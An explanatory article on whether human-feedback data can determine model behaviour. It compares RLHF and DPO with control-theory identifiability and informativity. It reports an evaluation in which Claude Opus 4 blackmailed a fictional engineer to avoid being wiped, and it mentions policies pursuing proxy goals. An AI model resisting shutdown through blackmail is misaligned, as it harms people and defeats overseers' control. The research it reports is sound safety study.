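# Whether human feedback data can determine intended model behaviour

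## How human feedback is used to train AI models

Feedback training adjusts an AI model according to people's judgements of its outputs. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers that a chatbot has written, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will choose. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the second network scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that developers use this method because qualities such as politeness or tone are hard to pin down in a single correct answer, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

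People can judge only a small sample of what a model may later have to do, so their judgements may not be enough to determine its behaviour. Engineers face a version of this problem in system identification, where they work out the equations of a physical system from measurements. They have exact conditions for when the measurements are sufficient.

This problem appeared in the AI company Anthropic's Claude 4 models in 2025. Most of the data used to train them to behave well came from ordinary chat and included no cases of the model using software tools to act by itself. Researchers then gave the models a fictional company's email to handle, which revealed that the company planned to wipe the model and that the man responsible was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The longer technical account, *Teaching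 Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes this largely to gaps in the safety training. It hypothesises that the model fell back on its pretraining where the safety training gave too little coverage. Pretraining is the earlier phase in which the model learned to predict large amounts of text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, misconduct became more frequent when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits the hypothesis. Anthropic has since changed the training, and no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has blackmailed anyone in this test.

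### From labels to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that became standard. The researchers started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained on internet text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. This supervised stage produced the starting model for the later stages.

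The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses were sampled from the supervised models. Ranking is an efficient way to gather labels, because a ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. In an earlier experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people only picked the best of four responses. The reward model, a network with six billion parameters, learned from the comparisons to give each response a single number.

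To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A reward difference of 2 would raise the chance to 88%, and equal rewards would make it 50%. The formula can also be used to estimate the difference in reward from labellers' choices. If 73 labellers in 100 choose A, the estimated difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same chances as 2 and 1, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

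Training the reward model means finding the parameters that make the observed labels most probable under this formula. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and response, and training is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards, produces 4,096 such features, so even this simple version has thousands of weights to estimate from the labels.

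The labels are noisy because labellers make mistakes and differ in taste. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. When they trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labellers, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose data they had seen. This is good evidence that the reward models had learned something the labellers shared, but little evidence about anyone else's preferences. The researchers describe the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

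### From a reward model to a policy

No person judges anything in the last stage of training. The model receives a prompt, writes a response, and the reward model scores it; an algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this. Left unchecked, the process drifts towards odd responses that exploit errors in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

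average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here y is a response to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the starting model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

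Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula round. If every reward function has a matching ideal policy, then a policy can stand in for a reward function:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. The remaining expression contains only the policy and the starting model, so developers can train the policy directly on the labels. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, with larger steps where the policy's implied ranking is more wrong. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. According to Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, DPO is easier to overfit because its penalty for drift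 is only implicit and holds at the ideal solution, not during training.

Leading laboratories now combine these methods with others. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says that the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 was meant to give the model the values in a written constitution. This training used synthetic data from other models and may also have used user feedback.

### The comparison with system identification

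Training an AI model on human feedback has a counterpart to each step an engineer might take to control a room's temperature. The engineer might vary the heater's power, record the temperature, fit an equation to the records and use the equation to design a thermostat.

| System identification | Feedback training |
|---|---|
| Input: heater power | Query: a prompt with two responses |
| Output: measured temperature | Label: the response the person chose |
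| Unknown system: how the room heats and cools | Reward function: the standard the person judges by |
| Fitted equation | Reward model |
| Controller: the thermostat | Policy: the trained AI model |

If a heater runs at constant power throughout, records of the room's temperature cannot show how quickly the room responds to a change in power. Inputs have to vary enough to affect every part of the system that is still uncertain. Engineers call this condition persistent excitation, and *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) states it for linear systems. A set of queries that all concern polite conversation has the same defect as the constant heater power, because it varies too little.

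The comparison is less exact in the table's last row. An engineer can usually compute the thermostat's rule from the fitted equation and inspect it. Developers obtain a policy by further training a very large network that already tends to behave in certain ways. Feedback training therefore has two unknowns, the reward function and the policy, and a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

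### Why the right reward may not give the right policy

Imagine that the labels had settled the reward function completely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out what perfect training would then produce. If a share α of people prefer response A to response B, the ideal policy satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

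Suppose the starting model is ten times as likely to write B as A in the earlier pair, where 73% prefer A. With β at 1, the trained model is still almost four times as likely to write B, the worse response. With β at 0.1, it is about 2,200 times as likely to write A. The same labels lead to opposite behaviour because the developer chose a different β, which determines how far training moves the model from a starting point that the labels did not shape.

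Real training falls well short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues checked how often 2024 models gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability, and most did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. For one of them, Zephyr 7B, the figure was 54% after correction for length, where perfect optimisation would typically have reached 98%. DPO seldom reversed a ranking that the starting model got wrong. The probabilities a model gives to two fixed responses don't measure the quality of what it writes itself, and the researchers do not recommend using them as a test of quality. But the results do show that the starting model's rankings can survive training on labels that contradict them.

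*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proved that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. The training algorithm relies on differences in score among the responses that the current model is likely to write, so it makes little progress when those scores are nearly equal, even if their order is correct. The minimum training time is proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. A reward model that works well for one language model can produce almost no improvement in another. The proofs comparing reward models cover a simplified kind of policy, but experiments on models of up to eight billion parameters supported their conclusions. In some of these experiments, a substitute reward model gave better results than the true reward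 function.

Both results concern situations that occur in training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) stresses that in other situations a policy can fail even if every reward it received was correct. When the true goal is correlated with something else during training, the policy may learn to pursue that other thing instead, and do so competently.

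Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither people's predicted choices nor the best policy. Labels can therefore fully determine the best policy even when they leave the reward function partly undetermined.

The Claude case shows signs of trouble with both unknowns. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in their tests, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. The data plainly showed the right behaviour, but the policy did not fully learn it. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's own reward model worked even worse. The researchers believe this reward model was poorly calibrated on such situations, which would be a gap in the estimate of the standard.

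### Armstrong's three kinds of knowledge

The comparison with system identification had appeared in writing on AI alignment by September 2020. Stuart Armstrong was looking for ways to infer human preferences, and the comparison inspired his post *Learning human preferences*. He credits the idea to Rebecca Gorman and says he is not an expert in the engineering.

Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent, whether a person or a machine. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy, the full map from inputs to outputs. White-box knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the outputs. Structured white-box knowledge, his own term, also includes what the algorithm's parts mean, such as which module represents beliefs, which represents preferences, and which selects actions.

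Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so even complete knowledge of a program's behaviour is not enough to identify its algorithm. For example, adding a calculation whose result is never used changes any program's algorithm without changing its behaviour. Engineers deal with this by choosing whichever model suits their purpose, or by fixing a class of models in advance and using data to choose among them. They call the second method a grey-box approach. Reward modelling is a grey-box approach because developers assume in advance that people's choices depend on a single number for each response.

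The algorithm also doesn't determine what its modules mean. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" on two modules leaves the structure of the diagram unchanged. Favouring simple explanations helps in choosing between algorithms, but according to Armstrong it doesn't help in labelling their modules and may do harm. The simplest division of an agent can be a degenerate one, in which the action selector does nearly everything and the other two modules only pass information along. One commenter doubted this, arguing that boundaries between modules add little to the length of a description, and that a description of a hockey game is shorter if it separates what the teams want from how they play, because the teams switch sides. The reply in the thread was that the division that best shortens a description will probably not be the one that best isolates preferences.

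Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions by hand, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. He argues that observation cannot supply these assumptions because it can reveal, at most, a person's internal workings (the "white box"). Labels are observations of behaviour, so if he is right, no number of labels could show on their own whether a choice reflects the labeller's values or a mistake.

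A more basic objection in the comments is that there may be nothing to find. An agent may have internal parameters a, b, c and d, and its preferences may be some function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers ever compute. In that case, no module could correctly be labelled as the agent's preferences. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might prove a natural way once someone has defined them well. He had gone further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), where he wrote that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that people choose to adopt.

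A reward function can be useful even if nothing in a labeller's head corresponds to it, as long as the number it gives each response predicts which response the labeller will choose. But several reward functions may predict the recorded choices equally well and still disagree about a query that nobody has answered. If preferences are only an interpretation of people's choices, the only fact about the labeller that could make one of these functions correct may be the answer they would give to that query.

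## When data are enough to determine a system

Engineers also find that several models can fit the same data but disagree about what would happen next. Control theory has three concepts for such cases. Structural identifiability fails when the equations contain parameters that no measurement could separate. Persistent excitation fails when the inputs vary too little to distinguish the models. Informativity holds when every model that fits the data leads to the same decision, so the disagreement does no harm.

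### The three notions in a heated room

A model is structurally identifiable if perfect measurements, free of noise and as numerous as anyone could want, would fix its parameters. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than the air outside in hour t, and let u(t) be the heater's power. One possible model is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e·c·u(t)

where a is the share of its extra warmth that the room keeps from one hour to the next, e is the heater's efficiency, and c is the warming that each unit of heat produces. This model is not structurally identifiable. An efficient heater in a room that is hard to warm produces exactly the same temperatures as an inefficient heater in a room that is easy to warm, so the records can reveal the product e·c but never its two factors. Engineers can get round this by treating the product as a single parameter b. Comparisons between responses have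 a similar defect, since adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing.

Persistent excitation concerns the inputs. Suppose the heater has run at one unit of power for days and the room has settled at 10 degrees above the outside air. Every hour then yields the same equation, 10 = 10a + b. The values a = 0.9 and b = 1 satisfy it, and so do a = 0.5 and b = 5. In the first case the room loses a tenth of its extra warmth each hour, and in the second it loses half. Another month of records at the same setting would not determine a and b, but switching the heater off for an hour would. If the room is then 9 degrees warmer than outside, a must be 0.9 and b must be 1.

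Whether data are informative depends on what the engineer wants to do. The records from the settled room are informative for keeping it at 10 degrees. The engineer needs neither number for this, because leaving the heater at one unit is right for every pair that fits. The records are not informative for bringing the room to 15 degrees within the hour, because the heater would need six units of power under the first pair and two under the second.

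*Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) gives the general definition. It starts with a class of systems that contains the true one, and considers every system in the class that could have produced the data. The data are informative for a property if all of these systems have it, and informative for a control task if a single controller works for all of them. The engineer cannot tell which of these systems is the true one, so a controller is guaranteed to succeed only if it works for every one.

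### The rank condition

Most systems need more than one number to describe their state. If the state x consists of n numbers and the input u of m numbers, the linear model becomes

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where the matrix A describes how the state develops by itself and B describes how the inputs change it. An engineer who has recorded several steps can collect them into three matrices, with one column per step. X₋ contains the states before each step, U₋ the inputs and X₊ the states afterwards, so that X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋.

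Suppose that another pair of matrices, A′ and B′, fits the same records. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

0 = (A − A′)X₋ + (B − B′)U₋

Put the two differences side by side, and each row is a list of n + m numbers. Stack the states on top of the inputs, and each recorded step is also a list of n + m numbers. The equation requires every row to give zero when multiplied by every recorded step. If the steps point in n + m independent directions, only a row of zeros can do this, so A′ equals A and B′ equals B. If they point in fewer directions, some other row also gives zero. The engineer could add any multiple of it to any row of A and B and obtain a different system that fits equally well. The data therefore identify the system exactly when

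rank [X₋; U₋] = n + m

where the semicolon means that X₋ stands on top of U₋. In the settled room, n and m are both 1, and every recorded step is the pair (10, 1). The rank is 1 and should be 2. Switching the heater off adds the pair (10, 0), which supplies the missing direction. In general the engineer needs at least n + m steps, and a step that merely combines earlier ones adds nothing.

The rank condition involves the states, which the engineer does not choose directly. In 2005, Jan Willems and colleagues published a theorem, now known as the fundamental lemma, that gives a guarantee based on the inputs alone. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order k if its stretches of k consecutive inputs, written as columns, include as many linearly independent columns as their length allows. With constant power, every stretch of two hours is (1, 1), so the order is 1. Two hours on followed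 by one hour off gives the stretches (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the order is 2.

The lemma applies to controllable systems, in which some sequence of inputs can take the state from any value to any other. If the inputs are persistently exciting of order n + L, then every course the system could take over L steps is a weighted sum of stretches from the one recording. Order n + 1 is enough for the rank condition.

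This guarantee requires at least (n + 1)(m + 1) − 1 steps, or 230 for a system with 20 states and 10 inputs, although 30 well-chosen steps could satisfy the rank condition. The extra steps are needed because the inputs are chosen before anything is known about the system. A particular system may need much less than the guarantee requires. For example, constant power is enough to identify the room if it starts cold, because the temperature is still changing and supplies the variation that the heater does not. But Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) proved in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* that no weaker condition on the inputs works for every controllable system. For any input sequence that falls short, they showed how to construct a controllable system and a starting state whose records leave some of the system's behaviour undetermined.

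### What engineers can do without identifying the system

Van Waarde and colleagues give an example with two states and one input. The system starts at (0, 0). The engineer applies an input of 1 and the state becomes (1, 0), then applies an input of 0 and the state becomes (0, 1). Because the starting state is zero, A plays no part in the first step, which reveals B. In the second step the input is zero and the state is (1, 0), which reveals the first column of A. Nothing in the three state measurements bears on the second column, so the systems that fit are

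A = [0 a₁; 1 a₂], B = [1; 0]

with any values of a₁ and a₂. The rank is 2, one short of the 3 needed for identification. Yet every one of these systems is controllable. Starting from (0, 0), an input of p followed by an input of q takes the state to (q, p), so two steps can reach any state at all, whatever a₁ and a₂ are. From other starting states the system would also drift by an amount that depends on a₁ and a₂, but some choice of p and q would make up for it.

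The same records are not enough to stabilise the system, that is, to choose inputs that make every disturbance die away. The usual kind of controller sets the input to a fixed weighted sum of the states. Since a₂ could be arbitrarily large, any such controller would fail for some system that fits the records.

Even when each candidate system is easy to stabilise, there may be no single controller that stabilises them all. Van Waarde and colleagues show this with a system that has one state and follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t). It starts at 0, receives an input of 1 and moves to 1, which shows that b is 1 but leaves a unknown. If the engineer knew a, the rule u = −ax would bring the state to zero in one step. But a fixed rule u = Kx stabilises the system only if a + K lies between −1 and 1. K must therefore be between −2 and 0 if a = 1, and between 0 and 2 if a = −1, so no value of K works for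 both. Similarly, each reward function that fits a set of labels could have a good policy without any one policy being good for all of them.

In other cases a common controller does exist. Another of their examples is an unstable system with two states and one input, observed for only two steps:

| Step | State before | Input | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 1) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | −1 | (−0.25, 1) |

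Identifying the system would take three steps, and two numbers in A and B remain free, but the rule u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ still stabilises every system that fits the data. The inputs in the table already follow this rule, which gives −1 at both (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Because the system is linear and the two starting states are linearly independent, the records determine what would happen from any state under this rule. The free numbers affect only what would happen under other inputs. Van Waarde and colleagues proved that, in general, a controller can stabilise every system that fits the data only if each combination of state and input it would produce is a weighted sum of recorded ones.

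Optimal control is more demanding. In its classic form, the linear quadratic regulator, the engineer penalises squared deviations of the state and squared inputs, and looks for the controller with the lowest total penalty over all future steps. Van Waarde and colleagues proved that the data can determine this controller only if they identify the system, except in a special case where the optimal controller applies no input. To know that a controller is optimal, an engineer has to compare it with all the alternatives, including those that use inputs outside the recorded combinations.

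Stabilisation also loses much of its advantage when the controller receives only sensor outputs instead of the whole state. In that case, if the recorded inputs varied independently of one another, stabilising the system takes enough data to identify it. Some tasks need less data than identification does under certain conditions, but engineers have to prove this separately for each case.

Keeping the cost below a chosen limit demands more than stabilising a system but less than finding the optimal controller. Van Waarde and Mesbahi (2019), in *Data-driven parameterizations of suboptimal LQR and H2 controllers*, found that this does not require identifying the system either, but that the conditions on the data become harder to meet as the limit falls. They simulated a network with 20 states and 10 inputs, applied random inputs, and looked for the controller with the lowest cost they could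 guarantee. They found a controller that stabilised every system consistent with the data in 2 of 100 trials with 20 samples, 88 with 22 samples, and all 100 with 24 or more. The average guaranteed cost was very high at first, fell quickly as the number of samples grew, and reached the true optimum at 30 samples, which equals the number of states plus inputs (n + m).

### From unknown systems to unknown rewards

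The definition of informativity can be applied to feedback training by replacing systems with reward functions and the controller with a policy. Feedback is then informative for a purpose if at least one policy is acceptable under every reward function consistent with the labels. Developers would not need to know which of these reward functions is correct.

This is an analogy, and the theorems about linear systems do not prove anything about language models. One difference is that the control engineer knows the goal and has to learn how the system behaves, whereas in feedback training the goal itself is unknown. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, come closer to this situation. They study linear optimisation, in which the possible decisions are known but the objective contains an unknown vector of costs. Each query reveals one weighted sum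 of these costs. Their main result is that the queries are sufficient exactly when they span the differences between all the decisions that could turn out to be optimal, given what is already known. (The proof requires the set of possible cost vectors to be open and convex.)

In a simplified version of their hiring example, an employer wants to hire the best of three candidates, and the CVs already show that the third is worse than the other two. Only the difference in value between the first two matters. A query that measured this difference would settle the decision without revealing either candidate's value or anything about the third. If the employer can only interview candidates one at a time, interviewing the first two is enough.

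Without the CVs, the employer would have to compare all three. Bennouna and colleagues proved that when nothing is known about the objective in advance, the queries have to span the differences between all possible decisions. If the queries leave out a direction that matters, any decision method can incur an arbitrarily large loss under some objectives. Prior knowledge can therefore replace much of the data that would otherwise be needed.

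Their result also qualifies the pessimistic finding about optimal control. The best candidate stays the same over a wide range of values, so the employer can find the optimum without knowing the objective exactly, whereas the linear quadratic regulator usually shifts with small changes in the system. Feedback training can resemble either case, depending on the training objective. If the policy only had to give the highest-scoring response, many reward functions would lead to the same policy, as in the hiring decision. But the usual objective also penalises departures from the starting model, so any change in the difference between two responses' rewards changes the ideal policy. To determine that policy exactly, the labels would have to fix the reward differences between all the responses the starting model might give to a prompt.

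Developers can fit a reward model to feedback data or train the policy directly, as DPO does. Control engineers debate a similar choice between identifying a system first and computing a controller straight from the data. A later survey by van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, suggests that this debate may not be the most fundamental one, because neither method works unless the data contain enough information. Leaving out the reward model may make training simpler, but it cannot add a judgement that is missing from the labels.

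### Where the analogy strains

The 2019 theorems assume that the true system belongs to the class being considered and that the measurements contain no noise. Neither assumption is certain to hold in feedback training.

Developers have to choose a class of reward functions, which can be too narrow or too broad. A class that is too narrow may not contain the standard that people actually use. People's choices may not even follow from a single number per response. In either case, a policy could be acceptable under every reward function in the class that fits the labels and still be unacceptable to the people who gave the labels.

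If the class is too wide, the labels rule out too little. If it includes every possible reward function, for example, labels about polite conversation are consistent both with a reward function that favours blackmail when a model handles a company's email and with one that forbids it. No policy is acceptable under both. Some assumption has to connect the cases that people judged with the cases they did not. In the control examples, that assumption is linearity, which allows n + m independent measurements to determine what the system will do from any state under any input. A reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features has a similar structure, and a later section applies a rank condition to the differences between responses' features.

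Large neural networks have no such simple structure. Developers cannot list every reward function that a network could represent and that fits the labels, or check a policy against all of them. The network's weights are not even structurally identifiable, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. This ambiguity is harmless, since only the outputs matter. Ambiguity is a problem when different sets of weights give the same outputs on the labelled responses but different outputs elsewhere.

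Noisy labels make it harder to define which reward functions are "consistent" with the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a much worse response has some chance of winning a comparison, so taken literally, every reward function with finite values is consistent with every finite set of labels. One way to repair the definition is to imagine unlimited labels for each query, which would reveal the exact share of people who prefer each response. The other is to exclude reward functions that make the observed labels very improbable, though this risks excluding the right one.

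Control theorists have also extended informativity to noisy data. In the results that van Waarde and colleagues review, the engineer assumes a known limit on the noise and looks for a controller that works for every system consistent with the data and this limit. Bennouna and colleagues proved that a sufficient dataset still leads to an optimal decision if the errors are small enough, although how small they must be depends on the true objective. A similar limit would be hard to justify for labellers, who may share a misconception and make the same mistake every time.

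### Is acceptable behaviour more like stabilisation or optimal control?

How much feedback developers need depends partly on how much they ask of the model. Seeking the best possible response to every prompt is close to optimal control. The task looks more like stabilisation if developers only want to rule out a few serious kinds of misconduct, since many policies would achieve that. Much of what people want from an assistant lies between the two, as in van Waarde and Mesbahi's experiment, where a loose limit on control cost required fewer data than a tight one.

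The comparison with stabilisation is encouraging because it suggests a cautious strategy. The controller in the two-step example succeeded by keeping to combinations of state and input that the engineer had observed. A policy could similarly keep to the kinds of response that people have judged. The penalty for moving away from the starting model has roughly this effect when most of the judged responses came from models similar to it, as in the work of Ouyang and colleagues.

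But users choose the prompts, so a policy controls only its responses. In a linear system, two well-chosen states were enough to show how the controller would perform from every other state. No small set of prompts shows how a language model will respond to all others. Staying close to familiar behaviour gives little guidance in an unfamiliar situation such as Anthropic's blackmail test.

Declining to act is sometimes safe under any standard, just as doing nothing is optimal in the special case of the linear quadratic regulator. But under many reasonable standards, refusing to answer an urgent medical question would be a serious failure. Whether refusal is acceptable under every reward function that fits the labels depends on the labels and on which reward functions developers are willing to consider.

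Even if an acceptable policy exists, a trained model may not follow it. In the linear case, van Waarde and colleagues give formulas for computing a suitable controller from the data, and the engineer can install that controller directly. But model developers have to rely on training to produce the policy, and Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved at times after training on transcripts demonstrating good behaviour.

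## What unlimited comparisons would reveal about a reward function

Suppose developers could put every possible query to people as often as they liked, and the answers followed exactly the formula the developers assume. They could then easily tell apart any two reward functions, except those that predict the same answers to every query. The next section considers what happens when the formula is wrong.

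*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much of this ambiguity remains under several kinds of feedback. It treats each kind of feedback as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns the unlimited data that people judging by R would produce. This splits all reward functions into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). No amount of such data can distinguish between reward functions in the same group.

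A use for the learned reward is another function, g. It might return, for example, all the policies that are optimal under R. The use tolerates the ambiguity if all members of a group give the same result, that is, if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In this example the test is stricter than informativity, which requires only that the members of a group have one acceptable policy in common. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same two steps for agents with several goals at once, first finding the rewards that give the same comparisons and then asking which guarantees survive.

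### The undetectable constant

In the simplest case, people compare responses to a single prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so no comparison can reveal a constant C(x) added to the reward of every response to that prompt. Asking people to rank many responses at once doesn't reveal it either. The usual ranking model, Plackett–Luce, assumes people pick the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives a proof that the constant cancels at every step.

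If the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons may leave some of the weights undetermined for the same reason. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only the directions that affect reward differences. For example, prompt length is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the labels provide no information about that feature's weight.

For a single prompt, choice rates reveal the difference between any two responses' rewards. Comparing every response with one reference response would therefore determine all the rewards for that prompt, up to a constant added to all of them.

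The constant has no effect on the ideal policy either. Adding it to the reward multiplies both the numerator of that policy's formula and Z(x) by e^(C(x)/β), so the factor cancels. It changes the average reward over all prompts by the same amount for every policy.

This works because users choose the prompts. If a model's response could influence what the user asked next, the constants might matter, because a response that steered the user towards prompts with a large C(x) would seem better than it was. One has to look at rewards over several steps to see what comparisons reveal in longer interactions.

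### Comparing whole courses of action

Skalse and colleagues study an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action a in a state s, moves to a state s′, which may be random, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a complete sequence of these transitions, and a fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory. The return of either is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the first multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. People's choices between two trajectories follow the logistic formula, with returns in place of the rewards of responses.

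In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to alter the rewards without altering which policies are optimal. It is called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states in which the process ends, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each later state's potential is then added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and therefore cancels. Only the starting state's potential remains, so a trajectory's return changes by −Φ(s₀).

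Suppose an agent drafts a report and then finishes it, with γ at 0.9. Drafting earns 0 and finishing earns 10, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the drafted state is given a potential of 10 and the other states a potential of 0, drafting earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and finishing earns 10 − 10 = 0, so the return is still 9. The first reward function rewards only finishing and the second rewards only drafting, but people who compare only complete pieces of work would give the same answers under both.

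Skalse and colleagues proved that logistic comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward function except for two things, one of which is potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential. This shaping shifts every return equally. The shift has to be the same for all trajectories because people in their setting also compare trajectories with different starting states. Labellers of chatbot responses compare only responses to the same prompt, so the shift can differ from prompt to prompt.

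The other thing comparisons cannot determine is the reward of unreachable transitions, which no trajectory from a starting state could include. These rewards can take any value without affecting a comparison. Skalse and colleagues call a change to them a mask. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar limit for language models, where comparisons identify reward differences only for the responses they cover.

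Both kinds of ambiguity are harmless while the environment stays the same, but together they can do damage if it changes. Suppose the agent could never abandon a draft during training, so the reward for abandoning one is unconstrained. A learned reward function might give 9 for drafting and 0 for both finishing and abandoning. If the agent later becomes able to abandon drafts, an abandoned draft earns as much reward under this function as a finished report.

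Comparisons of fragments reveal more. In the theory, people can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, which has no steps and a return of zero. The reward of the transition is then the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of people who prefer the transition to the empty fragment. Skalse and colleagues proved that fragment comparisons determine every reward except those of impossible transitions. In the example, people would be indifferent between drafting and doing nothing under the first reward function, and would nearly always prefer drafting under the second. But the result depends on these flexible queries, and a person might find it hard to say whether one step of a long task is better than no step without imagining what comes next.

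### Why inconsistent answers reveal more

An ordinal label shows which of two outcomes is better, and cardinal information also shows by how much. Suppose one reward function gives three outcomes the values 0, 1 and 10, and another gives them 0, 9 and 10. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so a person who always chose the better outcome would answer every comparison the same way under either function.

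The two reward functions rank risky options differently. A fair gamble between the lowest and the highest outcome has an average reward of 5. The gamble is better than the middle outcome under the first function, which gives the middle outcome a reward of 1, and worse under the second, which gives it a reward of 9. An agent faces choices like this whenever it is unsure what its actions will lead to.

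Logistic answers distinguish the two functions. The chance of choosing the middle outcome over the lowest is 0.73 under the first function and 0.9999 under the second, where about one answer in 8,000 favours the lowest. Someone who sometimes chooses the worse outcome therefore gives more information than someone who never does, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much the outcomes differ in reward.

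Comparing gambles could also reveal cardinal information, even if people made no mistakes. Under the first function, a person would be indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best outcome and a 90% chance of the worst. Under the second, the gamble would need a 90% chance of the best outcome. Skalse and colleagues found that error-free choices between such gambles over trajectories, which they call lotteries, determine everything that logistic comparisons of whole trajectories do, except the overall scale of the rewards.

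| What people compare | Answers | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Logistic | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories | Logistic | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Lotteries over trajectories | Error-free | The same as for logistic comparisons of trajectories, and the scale of the rewards |
| Fragments | Error-free | Scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, anything that preserves the order and sign of the rewards |
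| Whole trajectories | Error-free | At least shaping with equal starting potentials, scale and unreachable transitions |

Error-free comparisons of fragments sometimes reveal more about a reward function than the gamble example suggests. If a person is exactly indifferent between one step of a first kind and two steps of a second kind, the first reward must be 1 + γ times the second. In environments without such ties, the comparisons reveal only how the person ranks the fragments.

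The unknown scale doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, but it matters for the usual training objective, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The logistic model avoids this problem only by assuming that the amount of noise in people's answers is known, because rewards twice as large with answers twice as noisy would produce the same choice rates.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that comparisons with logistic noise are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but error-free comparisons in general are not. They add that the first result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, because many other kinds of noise would not reveal cardinal information.

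Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that real choice rates measure how important a difference is. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. If the two choice rates are equal, the Bradley–Terry model must treat the two improvements as equally large, but the rates may only reflect how easy each difference is to see.

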